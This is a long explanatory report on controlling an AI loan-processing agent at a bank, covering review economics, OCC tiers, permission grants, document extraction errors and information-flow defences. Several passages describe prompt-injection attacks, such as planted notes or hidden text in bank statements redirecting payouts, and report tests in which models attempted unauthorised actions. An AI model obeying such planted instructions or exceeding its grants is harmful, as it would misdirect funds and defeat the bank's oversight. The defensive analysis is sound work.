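If reviewers catch only 5% of the errors, the saving falls to $10, which is less than the review costs. The agent still should not pay out alone, because without a review the bank would lose an average of $200 per payout. Since this review would only reduce that loss to $190, the bank needs a different control, such as software that compares the account number with the one staff have already verified.

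Rearranging the formula shows that confirmation is worth its cost once the unrecoverable loss exceeds c / (p × q), which is $2,500 with the original 1% and 60%. A bank could use that figure to set the amount above which the agent must ask for confirmation.

Testing gives only an upper limit for p, which is about 1% after 300 independent trials without an error. The bank can estimate q by putting known errors into the review queue. The cost should include delay and any good payments that reviewers refuse, which could raise it well above $15.

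An average p can also be misleading. If nearly all the errors come from one kind of application, reviewing only that kind would catch most of them and require far fewer reviews.

### What the cost rule omits

The formula treats each action as separate, but an agent's errors can be correlated. Suppose the agent misreads statements from one bank. Any applicant who uses that bank could be affected, and the agent could make 100 wrong payouts in the same week. At $20,000 each, the loss would be $2 million. The long-run average loss might be the same as if the errors were scattered, but a small lender could survive scattered errors and still fail in that one week. Capping the agent's total daily payouts limits these concentrated losses, which the formula cannot do because it considers one action at a time.

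Errors by the agent and the reviewer can also be correlated. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a bank statement will probably accept a figure that the agent misread, so q is lower for the errors that the review is meant to catch.

Unfair treatment has little effect on the calculation because L counts only the bank's losses. A wrongful refusal costs the bank some interest but may put the applicant out of business. If L for a refusal is $500, the formula gives a saving of $3, so the bank would never review one. A person checking refusals one at a time would not easily notice that they fall mostly on one ethnic group, so somebody has to compare outcomes across many applications.

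The formula is useful for choosing among lawful options, but legal duties apply whatever the expected loss. A bank cannot skip sanctions screening just because the expected loss is under $15. US fair-lending law also covers business credit, and it requires lenders to notify applicants of refusals.

### The OCC's risk tiers

The most detailed official treatment of these choices is *Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The OCC issued it on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54 to give its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, in line with a recent executive order.

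The OCC gives four illustrative tiers, summarised here from Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026):

| Tier | Typical use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with partial or full autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, while a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
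| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with mandatory human approval; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees, general coding help |

The loan agent could belong in any of the top three tiers depending on its task, even if the underlying model is the same. Summarising documents for a credit officer resembles the tier 3 example, assisting with underwriting is in tier 2, and approving loans in real time or paying them out is in tier 1. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

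To classify a use of AI, the OCC suggests factors that overlap heavily with the four ratings above. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists consequence, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions, among others. Speed of detection is not on that list, but it would be a useful addition for a bank.

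A bank that uses the tiers to choose its controls will be reasoning in a circle, because the description of tier 3 already includes mandatory human approval. Adding a reviewer can therefore move a use down a tier even if the reviewer catches almost nothing. Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", and advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions. A bank can avoid the circularity by rating each action as though nobody will review it before choosing the review.

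OCC examiners may treat it as a control failure if a system acts outside its approved purpose, even when the result looks reasonable. An example would be an agent that pays the loan correctly but also updates the applicant's address.

### Which official positions are binding

The OCC framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves. The framework contains no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points to its permissive wording, such as what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC expects to update the framework.

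Examiners can still criticize a bank over its agent, but not merely for departing from the framework. Crowell & Moring explains that, under standards in force since 2 November, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address, only for an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. A refusal that breaks fair-lending law would qualify, whether an employee or an agent made it.

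According to Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI in every routine examination by the middle of the year, mostly to gather facts. The OCC's updated guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional scoring model but not the agent that calls it, which falls under the new framework.

The FSB cannot bind firms either, and firms can choose which of its sound practices to adopt. For agents that handle money, its June draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the transaction. The October version goes further on approval, CNA reports, and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask. For the loan, triggers might include an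 amount above $2,500, a name that differs between two documents, or any step outside the task.

UK firms remain bound by existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to hold a named executive responsible for failures in that person's area. Neither *The Mills Review* nor the good-practice report that the FCA issued on 19 October 2026 imposes new binding requirements.

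Insurance supervisors have mostly written about AI in general. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that many states have since issued. Under the bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the possible harm to consumers and consider how much people are involved in the final decision. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, took a similar risk-based approach in an opinion to national supervisors in August 2025. Both documents explain how existing law applies to AI, but neither sets a maximum amount that an agent may underwrite or pay alone.

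The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they price life or health insurance or score individuals' credit, and it requires human oversight of them. A company's application for a $40,000 loan falls outside those two uses.

### Whether people can keep up

Agents can work much faster than anyone can review their work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB draft as acknowledging that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that real-time monitoring becomes less practical as agents multiply.

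The time needed to review a loan application depends on which steps people check. Suppose a lender handles 50 applications a week and the agent makes 40 tool calls on each. Checking all 2,000 calls at five minutes each would take 167 hours, or more than four full-time employees. Confirming only the decision and the payout, at 15 minutes each, would take 25 hours. Time is therefore a strong objection to reviewing every step, but a much weaker one to reviewing only the few that nobody can reverse.

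Some institutions have staff review rules instead of individual cases. At the large bank whose agent proposes fraud detection rules, staff could not read the more than 80 million signals monitored each day, but analysts can approve each new rule. This works less well in underwriting, where the agent interprets each applicant's documents individually and there may be no rule to approve in advance.

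The FSB's draft also describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its boundaries, and suggests that other AI systems may do some of the monitoring. A second model could pick out the applications that most need human review. But it may miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both come from the same supplier, so using one is a weak reason to remove the person from payout decisions. Ordinary software is better for exact checks, such as whether two account numbers match.

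The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, urged the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that alerts, automated checks and independent tests may work better than manual review for lower-risk and internal uses. GFMA's members have a financial interest in avoiding extra reviews, but the argument is sound for tasks like filing documents. It does not extend to payouts.

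*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes European policy for asserting that human oversight works without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires. The paper separates control, which operates before or during an action, from oversight, which operates afterwards or through policy. Preventing a bad payout takes control. If the payment settles in seconds, an employee watching a dashboard can only find out afterwards, even if the bank calls this "human-on-the-loop". The OCC defines that term to require a practical ability to intervene, so the bank would have to add a delay for monitoring to qualify.

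Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's concern that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. If applications double but the number of reviewers stays the same, each review gets half the time, and reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors, even though the bank would still have a signature on every payout. When reviewers can't keep up, it is better to slow the agent down, or to exempt small payouts from review and cap their total, than to rush every review.

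### Changing the limits after release

Live use gives the bank better evidence than testing, and the bank can use the cost rule to work out how much it needs. With q at 60%, L at $20,000 and c at $15, confirming payouts stops being worthwhile when p falls below 0.125%. To show that p is that low, the bank needs about 2,400 independent payouts without an error, since 3 / 0.00125 = 2,400. A single error raises the number to about 3,800. If the bank learns of errors only from reviewers, who miss 40% of them, it needs 4,000 payouts with no detected errors.

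A lender that makes 50 payouts a week would need 48 weeks to reach 2,400. Few lenders will keep the same model, prompt and tools for that long, and a major change weakens the earlier evidence. Reducing the possible loss is often quicker. If a short delay before each payment let the bank stop or recover most wrong payments, reducing L to $2,000, the saving from confirmation would drop to $12 even if the agent did not improve.

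Some errors take much longer to discover than others. A payout to the wrong account shows up within days, but a loan to a business that could never afford it may take a year to default. The bank could therefore relax confirmation of payouts well before confirmation of loan approvals. Wrong refusals are even harder to detect, because the bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Underwriters should therefore re-examine a random sample of refusals for as long as the agent has any part in them.

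Low override rates are weak evidence for widening a limit, because they may mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve everything. Placing known errors in the review queue helps distinguish the two explanations. The FSB's draft recommends investigating both consistent approval and frequent overrides.

When the evidence supports a wider limit, the bank should extend it in one direction at a time. It might let the agent approve renewals of up to $5,000 for existing customers, with a cap of ten a week, and have staff review a random sample afterwards. A good record on these renewals would support a higher cap, but it would be little evidence that the agent could safely approve $40,000 loans to new customers, which attract more determined fraudsters.

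Narrowing what the agent may do alone should take far less evidence than widening it. One payout to an account that nobody verified is reason enough to restore confirmation for all payouts while staff find the cause. A change to the agent itself is also reason enough to restore confirmation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change its behaviour. According to the FSB's final report, as covered in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's capabilities can also change when it gains new tools. For instance, giving the loan agent an email tool adds actions that nobody has rated.

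The bank can automate most tightening of the agent's limits. Software can restore the stricter limit whenever the model version changes, the error count passes a set figure or the review queue grows too long. A named person who does not gain from faster lending should still decide whether to widen a limit.

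## Enforcing the limits with permissions

A bank can write "never pay out a loan without approval" in the agent's prompt. The model will usually comply, but if it requests a payout anyway, the prompt cannot block the request. With permissions, software outside the model enforces the limit by rejecting any unapproved payout request, whatever the model has written.

### Written rules and actual controls

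Developers often write security rules that nothing enforces. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model reads these files as text, while the harness has separate built-in controls that can block an action. Without extra code, these controls could not enforce 84% to 96% of the security rules in the files, depending on how closely a control had to match the rule. For example, the harness can block a particular command, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets or tokens" because no built-in control detects secrets in files.

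The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Yan also measured whether a control existed, not whether anyone used it. The share of rules enforced could be lower, because some teams leave the controls off, or higher, because others write their own. Lenders' rules would probably divide similarly. A bank can enforce "no payouts" by withholding the payout tool, but the harness cannot check "send nothing until the officer has phoned" unless somebody logs the call.

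*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file on four coding agents and concluded that it worked as advice that each agent interpreted differently. The file lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third and barely affected the other three. The agents rarely tried to cross the security boundaries, so the study provides little evidence about whether written rules would stop an agent that did try.

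### One permission check, step by step

The bank first gives the agent its own credential, the identifier and access rights by which other systems recognise it. If the agent used a loan officer's password instead, the loan ledger could not tell the agent's actions from the officer's. The bank's permission system then issues a grant, which sets out what the agent may do on this piece of work and for whom. While the agent is reviewing the $40,000 application, the grant might be:

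```
grant:         LN-20931-review
agent:         loan-agent-07
acting for:    loan officer M. Osei
application:   LN-20931, applicant 4471
allow:         read_document, this application's files only
               get_credit_report, applicant 4471, one call
payout limit:  $0
issued:        09:00
expires:       10:00
```

The permission system signs the grant digitally, so any later change to it would show. Suppose the agent now requests a credit report on customer 4417 by mistake:

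1. The model writes the tool call. The harness attaches the agent's credential and the signed grant, which proves that the agent is acting for Osei.
2. A policy check, which is ordinary software outside the model, confirms that both are genuine and that the grant belongs to this agent.
3. The policy check compares the call's tool, arguments, customer, amount and time with the grant. The tool is allowed and the grant is still valid, but the customer is wrong.
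4. The harness blocks the call, records the refusal and returns the reason to the model, which can try again with the right number.

If everything had matched, the harness would have run the call and reduced the number of remaining credit reports to zero. The policy check also refuses anything the grant does not list, so if the bank adds an email tool next month, the agent cannot use it until somebody grants access. Under that rule the $0 payout limit is redundant, but it makes the prohibition obvious to staff who read the grant.

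Suresh and Gao (2026) built a similar system in *AgentCap*. Their sample permission for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Issuing a permission and verifying it each typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is fast enough for a bank to check every call.

Small faults in the policy check can be serious. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a similar system, ScopeGate, whose early version let through a payment amount of "NaN" ("not a number"). A test for amounts above the limit does not catch NaN, because NaN is not greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit.

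The policy check must also be the only way into the bank's systems. An agent that finds a ledger password in a configuration file could call the ledger directly.

### Least privilege and short-lived rights

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights that its current task needs. The sample grant covers only the review, so the agent would need a new grant to send the contract. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the bank cannot fully predict the agent's steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among its open questions. A practical approach is to start with a narrow grant for each stage and let the agent request more. Fixed rules or a member of staff, never the agent itself, decide whether to extend the grant.

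Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential can be misused. An application that takes four days will need many one-hour grants. Before renewing one, the permission system should check that the application is still open and that Osei is still responsible for it. It also has to carry over the count of calls, or the agent could pull a new credit report every hour. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar problem with retries, where one approval leads to several executions because each attempt receives a new single-use token. The system that issues the tokens has to keep a count that continues from one token to the next.

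An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with its own prompt. The sub-agent should never receive more rights than the agent that created it. AgentCap enforces this by comparing the new permission with the old one:

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. The marked letters are the sub-agent's values. If the loan agent has 40 minutes left to read the bank statements, it can give a sub-agent 10 minutes but not 60. The resource must stay the same, so the bank would need separate permissions for the statements and the identity document if a sub-agent should see only one of them. In Suresh and Gao's tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session.

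### The confused deputy

A program with broad access rights can misuse them on behalf of a user whose own rights are narrower. Computer scientists have called this the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. Suppose a trainee is allowed to see only her own branch's applications, but the agent's credential opens every application in the bank. If she asks the agent to compare her applicant with a customer of another branch, the document system accepts the agent's credential and releases the file.

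To prevent this, the policy check should allow an action only if the agent and the person it acts for both have permission to take it and the current grant covers it. The trainee's request then fails because she has no right to the other file.

This does not help when the request comes from a document. Suppose the agent is acting for an officer who may make payments, and a bank statement contains hidden instructions to pay a different account. The agent and the officer both have the necessary rights, but whoever wrote the instructions does not. AgentCap therefore also checks where sensitive arguments came from. A payment's recipient must appear in a source that the bank has marked as trusted, such as the officer's instruction, so the harness has to label data by source.

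Popular software for building agents leaves it to the bank to check whether the values in each tool call are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but none checked those values by default. In a demonstration, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the new account was not on a verified list.

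The choice of model also affects the risk. In a related test of 27 models, cheaper ones suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. A bank that switches to a cheaper model will therefore rely more on its permissions.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing tasks such as banking. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 33% of cases without AgentCap and in none with it, but AgentCap also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 7 percentage points when there was no attack. With the older GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 5%. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy did not restrict or fields that it had not labelled.

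### Separating maker and checker

Many banks require one person, the "maker", to propose a payment and another, the "checker", to approve it. The same rule suits identity holds, so that whoever proposes lifting a hold cannot also approve it. For the loan, the agent may prepare the $40,000 payout, but its credential should not allow it to approve payments.

That restriction alone still lets one person both start and approve a payment. If Osei tells the agent to prepare the payout and then approves it herself, the payment system records two identities. The rule should therefore bar the agent, its sub-agents and the person it acts for from approving the payment. Under the sample grant, another officer would have to approve it. Osei could reasonably approve the payout if the agent had started work automatically when the application arrived, so the bank needs to record who or what started the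 work.

AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding two conflicting rights at once, such as proposing and approving payments. In a small test, it blocked both forbidden combinations the researchers tried. But it compares only the rights held within one session, so an agent might propose a payment on Monday and approve it in a new session on Tuesday. To prevent this, the payment system has to store the proposer's identity with the payment and compare it with the approver's.

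Using a second agent as the checker meets the rule on paper, but it may share the first one's errors.

### Fixed rules and facts supplied by a model

Fixed rules work well for customer numbers, amounts and accounts, because the bank's systems already hold the correct values. They work less well for requests that nobody anticipated, such as an email to the applicant's accountant, which may or may not serve the application. A bank could have a second model decide whether to allow each call, but that model may give different answers to the same question, and a planted instruction may mislead it too.

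Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the work. A model answers five set questions about each call, and a fixed rule uses the answers to allow or refuse it. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. The agent then reads a planted note telling it to send the money to Eve instead, and the model assesses the proposed payment:

| Question | Answer for the payment to Eve |
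|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | An action |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Yes |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | Yes |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Yes, directly |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | No |

The last answer triggers a refusal, and the agent can then pay Bob. The researchers ran 7,545 attack cases with each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26% to zero, but the agent completed the user's task in only 50% of cases, down from 62%. The loss was much greater in open-ended work, such as a set of shopping tasks in which completion fell from 45% to 9%.

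MetaPermit's decisions also varied when requests were repeated. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each, using the other model, MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit gave the same decision all 20 times for 42% of the requests, up from 32% when the model decided directly. A bank still could not defend a payment control that changes its decision on identical facts. The fixed rule also cannot detect when the model has answered a question wrongly.

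*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, in which a model drafts a short-lived permission and fixed code checks it. Each part of the permission may come from only one kind of source. On the loan, an applicant's email could supply text for a credit memo but never the payout account. The code also refuses any draft that goes beyond what the user authorised.

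The researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so most of its protection comes from separating the sources. These results are preliminary because replaying recorded events does not show how IntentCap would perform against live attackers who adapt to it. The researchers also have not yet measured how much it slows the agent.

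A sensible design for the loan would keep fixed rules for the customer, amount and account, and use a model's answers only to add restrictions. A wrong answer could then delay an application or fail to catch a bad call, but it could not authorise a payment that the fixed rules forbid.

### Standards and JPMorgan Chase's plans

No complete standard for agent identity and authorisation exists yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on the subject with a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper considers adapting existing standards, including OAuth, which governs the tokens that give software access to other systems, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. Most of those who commented on this approach preferred it to inventing new standards, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form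 the basis of AI agents*.

In an August post, NIST warned against sharing people's credentials with agents, relying on long-lived tokens and granting overly broad access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The post also names several standards that could support a grant like the one above, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Rich Authorization Requests can express detailed permissions, Transaction Tokens carry authorisation along a chain of calls, AuthZEN gives software a common way to consult an outside policy system, and DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens.

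NIST followed these on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and it has not yet published its practical guide. Banks that build permission systems now should therefore expect to change them, which will be easier if they keep their rules separate from any one supplier's agent software.

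In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, JPMorgan Chase writes that authorisation should cover which action is permitted, in what circumstances, under whose authority and with what evidence. Its proposed practices include least privilege, checks at the moment of action and, for some higher-risk actions, approval by two people. The bank describes these as part of a framework it is still building, and gives no test results. It also notes that a bank using another company's agent may depend on that company for the necessary information and controls.

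### Permitted but still wrong

A call can pass every permission check and still be a mistake, sometimes because the policy itself is wrong. Suresh and Gao's software for analysing policies found one in which two conflicting rules prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer. Staff soon notice that kind of error when they need the action. A policy that allows too much can go unnoticed for longer, so the bank should test its policies with calls they should block.

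The records behind the check may also be wrong. If a fraudster has already persuaded staff to change the applicant's verified account, a payout to the fraudster will match the bank's records. Checking one call at a time also cannot detect several calls that are each permitted but together break a rule.

Permissions also do not test the agent's judgement. Suppose the agent misreads a $4,000 deposit as $40,000 and concludes that the business can afford the loan. It has opened only permitted files, a different officer approves the payout, and the money reaches the right account. Every check passes, but the bank has made a loan that the applicant cannot repay. To prevent that, somebody has to compare the figure with the bank statement before the bank pays out the loan.

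## Handling customer documents and identity evidence

The applicant for the $40,000 loan uploads bank statements, a tax return and a photograph of a passport. The bank cannot assess the loan without this evidence. It also cannot trust it, because the applicant, or anyone else who had access to the files, could have changed what they contain. Three different things can go wrong:

- The document is genuine, but the agent misreads a figure.
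- The agent reads the document correctly, but the document is forged.
- The document contains text that the model takes as an instruction.

A more accurate reader helps only with misreading. It will copy a forged figure faithfully, and it may read hidden instructions more reliably too.

### One misread figure

Suppose the business takes in $8,500 a month, but a stray mark on the scan leads the agent to read $85,000. The business already pays $2,400 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add $1,291 (three years at 10% interest). The bank allows debt payments of up to 35% of monthly income:

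- With the correct figure, $3,691 / $8,500 = 43%, and the application fails.
- With the misread figure, $3,691 / $85,000 = 4%, and it passes easily.

The agent recommends approval, every permission check passes, and an officer who reads only the agent's summary confirms.

Checking the figure against a second source would catch the error. The tax return shows income of $102,000 for the year, or $8,500 a month, while the agent's figure implies more than $1 million a year. Income changes from year to year, so the bank has to tolerate some difference, but not a tenfold one. Reading the same scan twice is a weaker check because the stray mark may cause the same error both times.

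Range limits take less work. Software could stop any application for a loan of this size that reports monthly income above $50,000. This would catch an income of $8,500 misread as $85,000 but miss one misread as $9,500.

Checking totals can also catch small errors. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the closing balance. Here, $3,200 + $8,500 − $7,900 = $3,800, which matches the statement. With the misread deposit, the result is $80,300.

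The bank can also require a link from each extracted value to its place on the page. The extraction tool returns the coordinates of a box around the value, and the review screen shows that part of the scan beside the extracted value. An officer can then compare the two in seconds, but the link helps catch errors only if someone makes the comparison.

When a check fails, the harness should stop the application and show both figures to staff. If the agent chooses between them, it may find a reason to reject the correct one.

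### Measured error rates in extraction

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven systems could extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic images of cheques. The researchers work for the insurer John Hancock, which was not selling any of the models. GPT-5 had the best F1 score of the commercial models, 0.928 out of 1, where both wrong and missing values lower the score. But it got all four fields right on 41.7% of the cheques. Dates were the hardest field, partly because models returned every string on the cheque that looked like a date. GPT-5 scored 0.970 on amounts.

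Training a small open model on about 3,000 similar cheques raised the share of cheques with all four fields read correctly to 88.9%. But a smaller model with the same training failed on 400 Indian-style cheques, giving the date as 06/05/2024 every time. All its training examples were from 2024. A bank that trains a model on its usual forms needs to test it on unfamiliar forms too.

The same team tested insurance application forms with 36 fields. GPT-4.1 got about 93% of the text fields right but only 48% of the checkboxes. Checkboxes could include answers that decide whether the insurer offers cover. All these commercial models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

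Long documents can also cause models to leave out entries. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those over 50 pages. General models often stopped before the end of a long list. On the loan, an agent that missed the last pages of withdrawals would overstate what the business can afford, though the totals would then not match.

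The researchers' company sells LlamaExtract, which came first in the test, so the ranking deserves some caution. The researchers report that general commercial models and coding agents did not return boxes around individual words. A bank that wants to link each extracted value to its place on the page may therefore need a specialised extraction tool.

Poor scans are particularly risky for lenders because they can corrupt a value without affecting its label, so the error looks like a normal entry in the application file. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) describes cases in which the system identified the right field but got the date or amount wrong.

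### Why stated confidence is not a check

A bank might ask the model how sure it is of each figure and have staff review only the doubtful ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) measured how well stated confidence separates correct extractions from wrong ones and found an AUC of 0.692. Given one correct and one wrong extraction, the model is more confident in the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

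A model's confidence in its answer may have little to do with what is on the page. If the stray mark looks exactly like a zero, nothing about it would lower the model's confidence in $85,000. Small models' confidence can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

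A model may also write likely text instead of what is on the page. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Greek and Arabic texts. All five vision-language models, which process images and text together, departed further from the altered text than conventional text-recognition software did. The study did not measure error rates on bank statements, but a model could "correct" an unusual figure in the same way. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a useful test, which is to blank out the image and ask the model again. If the model remains confident, its answer probably did not come from the page.

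An agent's stated confidence can still help staff decide which cases to review first, but it is a poor reason to skip checking the second source or the totals.

### Forged statements and identity documents

A competent forger makes the totals agree and keeps the income plausible. Following the link to the page only confirms that the forged figure appears there. A second source helps only if the forger does not control it, so an uploaded tax return is much weaker evidence than figures obtained directly from the tax authority or the applicant's bank.

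Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing country has digitally signed. Checking the signature is a stronger test than inspecting a photograph of the page. The bank also has to compare the passport with the person applying, because a genuine passport may be stolen.

AI tools have made convincing forgeries easier to produce. In *AI agents alone can't be trusted in verification*, Malyutin writes that traditional forgeries have fallen by 46% worldwide but risen by 33% in Europe, while fraudsters turn to AI-generated documents and video. Malyutin works for Sumsub, which sells identity verification, and the article gives no error rates for detecting these forgeries.

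A bank choosing a detector needs to know what share of forgeries it misses and what share of genuine documents it wrongly flags, preferably from an independent test on recent forgeries. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants submit forgeries, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 2% of genuine documents. It would flag 45 applicants with forged documents and 199 with genuine ones, and miss five forgeries. Fewer than one in five flagged applicants would be a fraudster, so a flag is a reason for staff to investigate but a poor basis for automatic refusal.

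The loan agent should receive the identity system's result and be unable to replace it with its own opinion of the photograph. Otherwise, a persuasive letter explaining why the passport looks odd could affect the outcome.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model reads the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text. If a document contains instructions addressed to the model, the model may follow them. A person looking at the page may not see them. Prompt warnings and text filters cannot rule this out, so the bank has to limit what an agent that follows such instructions can do.

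Permissions provide part of that limit, but the agent needs some sensitive tools for its ordinary work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts how the agent may use it. It works through labels:

1. When a tool returns data, the harness records the source of each value and marks it trusted or untrusted. An account number that staff have verified is trusted, while everything in an uploaded document is untrusted.
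2. When the model writes something new, the harness gives it the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted.
3. The harness keeps the label attached when it shortens the history, saves a note to memory or passes text to another agent.
4. Before running a tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the rule for that tool. The payout tool, for example, accepts only a trusted account number.

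In the earlier case of the accountant's email, the agent might copy the new account number into a summary and later request `pay_out(amount=40000, account="20938114")`. The harness would reject the call because the summary inherited the email's untrusted label, but it would accept the number that staff verified earlier. The rule applies whether the email was a mistake or an attack.

Labels can also protect confidentiality by recording who may read each item. If underwriters and fraud staff may read the credit report, and underwriters and branch staff may read the bank statements, only underwriters may read a memo based on both.

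The harness has to assign the labels itself, because a document can contain false claims about its own source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

Labels do not show whether a value is true, since the incorrect $85,000 and the correct $8,500 both come from an untrusted document. If the affordability test accepted only figures from trusted sources, the bank could never use an uploaded statement. The bank therefore needs a rule for when a value may become trusted, a change researchers call endorsement. For income, the rule might require that the figure match an outside record and that the totals agree. Endorsement should cover only that figure and leave the rest of the document untrusted.

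*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between information that influences a decision and evidence that supports it. Labels track possible influence, so the bank still needs the link to the page to see what supports a figure.

### Results for FIDES, RTBAS and Agent-Sentry

FIDES, a Microsoft system, enforces labels and also hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. That model sees only a placeholder, such as `#statement_2.text`, which it can pass to other tools. To get information from the text, it can send a question to a separate model that has no tools and can be restricted to a fixed form of answer. For example, "Does this statement cover the last three months?" needs only a yes or no, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. Text in the document can still cause the separate model to give the wrong answer.

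In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its label rules on. A defence that removed tools the task did not appear to need still let 20 attacks through.

This protection made the agent much less useful. Without any attack, the unprotected agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, which the label rules are meant to prevent. A stronger model, o1, made better use of the placeholders and raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The drop may be smaller with current models, but they cannot complete a task that the rules forbid.

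RTBAS, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, is designed to avoid unnecessary restrictions. Before each step, it predicts which earlier text the model needs and hides any other text with a more restrictive label. If the next call would still break a rule, it asks the user. A wrong prediction may hide useful text or cause an unnecessary question, but it does not let restricted text through unnoticed.

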